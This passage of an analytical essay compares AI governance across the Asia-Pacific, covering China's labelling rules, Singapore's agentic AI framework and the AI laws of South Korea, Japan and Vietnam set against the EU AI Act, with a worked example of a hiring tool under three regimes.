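China turned its earlier watermarking duties into a detailed system in March 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with it. The visible label must remain on an AI-generated image when a user downloads it. App stores must ask whether a service offers generative AI and check its labelling materials, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). People who post AI-generated content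 must declare it. The rules and a mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025.

*AI-Generated Content Labeling*, a survey by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes labelling as the most common element of the region's AI policy and finds that countries have not converged similarly on broader AI rules. Several countries have made labels mandatory since 2025. This supports Paulger's view that the shared measures of 2024 could develop into shared rules.

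The purposes of labelling still differ. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Yu Yonghe, a CAC official who wants labels to show who generated the content and where it came from, as well as whether AI made it. Such labels help viewers spot fake advertisements and help the state trace who made them. American companies such as OpenAI and Google use a voluntary scheme, C2PA, which attaches a cryptographic record of origin to a file. A file that meets one scheme may fail the other, so a company facing the same duty in two countries could need two technical systems.

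Whether labels work is also uncertain. Paulger noted in 2024 that text is easily separated from its metadata, as when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a new document. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* finds the Chinese system more comprehensive on paper than the EU's or the voluntary schemes, but questions whether it is as effective in practice. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* reports that enforcement intensified in 2026.

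Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that China has continued to add narrow rules, including some for AI services that imitate human personalities. Its legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft of a general AI law has appeared.

#### Singapore's guidance on agents and personal data

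Singapore extended its voluntary approach to AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing a database. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the new framework in January. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable for it, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly.

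Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that compliance is voluntary, but that an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. IMDA updated the framework in May, four months after its launch. A parliament could hardly amend a statute that quickly, which is a practical argument for guidance where technology is changing fast.

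Regulators have also explained existing law, as Paulger recommended, though his report may not have influenced them. The PIPC did so in its July 2024 guide, and Australia's privacy regulator issued guidance on generative AI that October. Singapore's PDPC followed in July 2026, confirming that the exception for public data covers web scraping. *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* (Koek and Curatella, 2026) reports that a company asking for consent to train a model must now mention AI specifically, and that a vague reference to "new product development" is not enough.

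#### Australia, India and ASEAN

In January 2024, Australia was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability, and in September it proposed ten of them. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. Paulger's description of Australia as consultative therefore still fits.

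India made a similar choice. The voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and recommend relying on existing laws for now. In February 2026, however, the government made labels mandatory for realistic synthetic media on online platforms. Labelling is the measure on which the region agrees most.

ASEAN has tried to coordinate AI governance through voluntary guidance. It published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. The supplement uses the same nine areas as Singapore's framework, which suggests that a national document can become a regional reference without a treaty. Paulger's appendix has entries for the G7, the United States and the EU but none for the first ASEAN guide, although the guide appeared three months before his report and Singapore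 is an ASEAN member.

This approach also has limits. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) report in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* that ASEAN released a roadmap for responsible AI in March 2025 but had not endorsed it by that August. They recommend harmonising approaches rather than enforcing uniform rules, and say the region's diversity has both benefits and drawbacks.

International standards could provide some of the common language Paulger wanted, but governments compete to write them. Xinhua's *中, AI 국제표준 78건 제정 주도...생성형 AI 리스크 대응 지침도 마련* (2026) reports a Chinese official's statement that China has led work on 78 international AI standards. China also worked with other countries on a standard for managing the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. Any of the five governments could agree that these are risks, but they would find it much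 harder to share a standard that also defined harmful content.

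## The AI laws of South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, Japan in May 2025 and Vietnam in December 2025. In his 2025 post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Paulger compares the South Korean and Japanese laws with the EU's AI Act. He describes the EU's law as precautionary and Japan's as mainly a way to promote economic growth, with South Korea's in between.

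### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's Act is a "fundamental law", a type of statute that sets principles and national policy and leaves detailed rules to other laws and guidelines. Paulger presents it as a response to weak investment. Japan ranked 12th in the world for private investment in AI in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which the Japanese government cites. The government wants Japan to be the "most AI-friendly country", so it avoided strict rules that might deter investors.

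The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, every other minister is a member, and its main task is to draw up a Basic AI Plan. The Act also gives responsibilities to local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. Citizens should learn about AI and cooperate with government policy.

According to Paulger, the only direct duty the Act places on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The Japanese text of Article 7 appears to be firmer, saying that businesses using AI must endeavor to become more efficient through it but must cooperate with the measures. This difference matters little while the Act has no penalties, but it is easily lost in a machine translation like the one Paulger used.

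He also suggests that the government could publicly name companies that seriously infringe people's rights, and that this might be a powerful deterrent because Japanese businesses value their reputation highly. He relies on Japanese press reports for the naming power. Article 16 of the Act requires the government to analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". It does not mention publishing names. The government could treat naming as one of those other measures, but a company could argue that such a damaging step needs an express power. Paulger calls the mechanism "name and shame" enforcement, which makes the Act sound stronger than its text.

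Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first Basic AI Plan in December 2025. The plan promotes wider use of AI, domestic AI development and a leading role for Japan in international AI governance. Paulger had expected that the plan might introduce a wide range of initiatives, but new duties with penalties would still need another statute.

### South Korea's AI Framework Act

Paulger contributed to the Future of Privacy Forum's post on South Korea's Act but did not write it. According to the post, the Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. The Act's main duties cover high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models.

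High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operates in a listed area. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add others by decree. A company must determine whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records.

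Companies offering generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI, and must label its output. Under the ministry's guidelines, which Eichen describes in detail in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the type of label depends on the setting. A notice on the screen is enough for content that stays inside a service, but content that users can download must carry its own label. A realistic AI-generated video must display a logo from beginning to end, although artistic works can use a less intrusive label.

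The rules for very large models apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Eichen explains that a model must also be state of the art and capable of widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights. The developer of such a model must update its risk documents every quarter and report serious incidents to the ministry within 24 hours.

The Act applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the South Korean market or users there, and requires the larger ones to appoint a local representative. It bans no uses of AI, exempts systems used solely for defence or national security, and caps administrative fines at 30 million won (about $20,000).

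The Act makes the science ministry responsible for AI but does not mention the role of the data protection authority, the PIPC. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the two to act as parallel regulators. The PIPC had already shown that it could act without an AI law when it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over possible breaches of data protection law. A company whose AI system uses personal data may therefore have to satisfy both the ministry and the PIPC.

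### A first year without fines

Companies asked the South Korean government to postpone the new duties. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused but promised to suspend fines. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Eichen points out that the ministry can still order a company to correct a breach during this period. However, it is less likely to discover a breach if it rarely investigates.

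IAPP's critical article calls the grace period "multi-year" and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The official minimum is one year, which Yoo (2026) also reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, just before the Act took effect. Fines could therefore begin in January 2027 if the ministry does not extend the pause.

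Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 promote AI further by requiring public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy. People who have difficulty using AI can also now get support. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) notes that industry was still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act began.

### One hiring tool under three laws

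Suppose a US company with a worldwide turnover of $2 billion sells employers an online tool that scores job applications and automatically rejects the weakest. The company has no office in South Korea. The table shows how the three AI laws would apply to it in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties on the company | Maximum fine | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | None | Now |
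| South Korea | Give notice of AI use; plan for risks, explanations and user protection; ensure human oversight; keep records; appoint a local representative | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Now, but with fines generally suspended |
| EU | Manage risks and data quality; keep technical documents and logs; inform employers; enable human oversight; ensure accuracy and security; appoint an EU representative | $60 million | From 2 December 2027 |

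EU fines depend on the type of breach. FPF's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* gives only the overall range, from €7.5 million or 1% of turnover to €35 million or 7%. The top level is for banned uses. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, carry a middle level of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, about 3,000 times the South Korean maximum.

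The gap is much smaller for a start-up. For small companies, the EU applies whichever limit is lower, so a firm with a turnover of $2 million would face at most $60,000. The South Korean maximum is fixed, so it would still be about $20,000, which is 1% of this firm's annual turnover but a negligible amount for a large company.

The EU's duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, set by an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment.

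Other parts of the EU Act already apply. If the tool included a chatbot that interviewed applicants, the company would have to make sure they knew they were talking to a machine. The law firm Cobalt notes that these transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the same 3% limit covers them. If the company extended the product to read the emotions of its customers' staff at work, it would generally be selling a banned system and could be fined up to $140 million. Neither Asian law bans such a product.

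In South Korea, whether the tool is high-impact depends largely on how the employer uses the scores. Eichen explains that a tool is generally not high-impact if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. It probably is high-impact if the review is a formality. The automatic rejections in this example make it hard for the company to argue that its tool is not high-impact.

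Even then, the ministry could fine the company for having no risk management plan only if the company disobeyed an order to correct the breach. The ministry can impose a fine without first issuing an order if a company fails to give notice that its product uses AI or fails to appoint a representative. The company needs a representative because its turnover is well above the threshold of 1 trillion won.

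A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position in South Korea than in the EU. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that the draft decree classed employers who use AI in hiring as "users", with no duty to explain how they used the AI. The ministry later adopted the decree largely as drafted. Under the EU Act, the applicant will be able to ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision.

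South Korea's data protection law fills some of this gap. It lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or demand an explanation of it. But an employer who approves every score without looking at it might argue that a person made the decision.

### Too blunt or too weak

Critics of South Korea's Act disagree about what is wrong with it. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, from a Washington think tank that focuses on technology and innovation, praises the Act's national strategy and support for industry but calls its regulatory duties blunt. ITIF's main objections are:

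- The definition of an AI system is broad enough to include ordinary statistical software.
- People can strip out labels, and labels do not address the harm that a deepfake or a false story causes.
- The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger it poses.
- Companies can complete all the required documents without making their systems any safer or fairer.

ITIF wants regulators to set measurable standards and test systems after release. This approach would suit the hiring tool, since a regulator could check whether it rejects equally qualified women more often than men. But someone has to design the test and decide how large a difference is acceptable, and some harms are harder to measure than a rejection rate.

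ITIF wrote before the government finalised the decree, and the final rules are somewhat closer to its position. Computing power alone does not bring a model under the rules for very large systems, and companies got the grace period ITIF had asked for. Companies still have to do the paperwork, but Eichen notes that they can reuse an impact assessment they have prepared under the EU Act, and that a deployer that has not materially changed a system can adopt parts of the developer's compliance work.

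South Korean campaigners made nearly the opposite complaint in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written for the digital rights group Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. They object that the Act bans nothing, defines high-impact AI more narrowly than the EU defines high-risk AI, and has no direct penalty for breaching the high-impact duties. They also object that it defines "affected persons" without giving them adequate rights or remedies. The government had argued that bans could hold back industry and that only the EU had adopted them.

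Chang and colleagues acknowledge some improvements on earlier bills. The final Act lets affected people file complaints, and its general principles include a right to a meaningful explanation where technically and reasonably possible. Their criticism of the penalties is still persuasive, because a company can ignore its high-impact duties until the ministry orders it to comply, then obey the order and pay no fine.

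The two criticisms can be reconciled. Testing the hiring tool for bias could protect applicants as a group, and a right of appeal would help the person it wrongly rejected. South Korea could adopt both and drop some of the paperwork.

### Same aims, different methods?

In his post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Paulger sees a global consensus on responsible AI, because all three laws refer at least implicitly to principles such as transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. He concludes that the laws differ in their legal tools, with the EU using detailed regulation, South Korea targeted duties and Japan voluntary guidelines.

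This is true of the broad principles, but Paulger's own comparison also shows different goals. He writes that Japan's main aim is economic growth, while the EU's is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Those priorities lead to different results when they conflict. The EU generally bars employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions, whatever safeguards they adopt, but South Korea and Japan do not. The governments disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable, and they would still disagree if they all used the same enforcement methods.

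The distinction is more useful where the governments want the same result. For example, all three want people to know when they are dealing with AI, which they can pursue through a voluntary guideline or a legal duty. A company could satisfy all three with one clear notice, translated for each country.

### Would companies move?

In the same post, Paulger leaves open whether companies will develop AI where the rules are lightest (regulatory arbitrage) or whether customers will come to treat compliance with EU law as a sign of quality.

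The territorial reach of the laws makes regulatory arbitrage harder. If a South Korean developer of hiring tools moved its engineers from Seoul to Tokyo, it would still have to follow South Korean law for every customer in South Korea. EU law likewise applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. To avoid a country's rules, a company would have to stop selling there or delay the features that are expensive to offer under those rules. Lighter rules could still attract research that never leads to a product sold abroad.

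Japan's record gives reason to doubt that light regulation is enough to attract investors. The country ranked 12th for private AI investment while it relied on voluntary guidelines and had no AI statute, which fits Paulger's point that data, computing power and talent also matter. However, one ranking cannot show how much investment Japan would have attracted under stricter rules.

심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Paulger's former employer, praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the Act's first year. AWS also said that inconsistent national rules discourage investment in AI. This concern differs from arbitrage because it suggests that companies facing many sets of rules may invest less overall rather than move to the most lenient country. AWS has an interest in lighter and more uniform rules, and its statement is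 not evidence that any company has relocated.

The clearest change so far has been to the rules. South Korea suspended its fines, and the EU delayed its obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months as part of an effort to simplify its legislation. Governments worried about losing investment may soften their laws before companies have any reason to leave.

### Vietnam and the "innovation-first" trend

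Paulger wrote in a 2025 post that Japan and South Korea appeared to be starting a regional trend towards "innovation-first" AI laws, in contrast to the EU. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence is a useful test of that claim because the National Assembly passed it after the post appeared. The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

Parts of the law fit his description. It creates a national fund for AI development, supports start-ups and lets companies test new products under relaxed rules. Companies already running AI systems when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance have 18 months.

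Other parts of Vietnam's law are closer to the EU's approach. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and requires an assessment of high-risk systems before companies put them into use. It also bans certain conduct, such as exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable people or using fake content to deceive people and cause serious harm. South Korea's Act has no such list of bans, and Japan's has neither bans nor risk categories.

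Vietnam therefore supports only half of Paulger's claim. Its government wants to promote AI, as Japan's and South Korea's do, but has not chosen a clear alternative to the EU model. Paulger appears to have published only a few paragraphs on Vietnam's law, in the Vietnam brief, and no comparison of it with the three laws in his Japan post.
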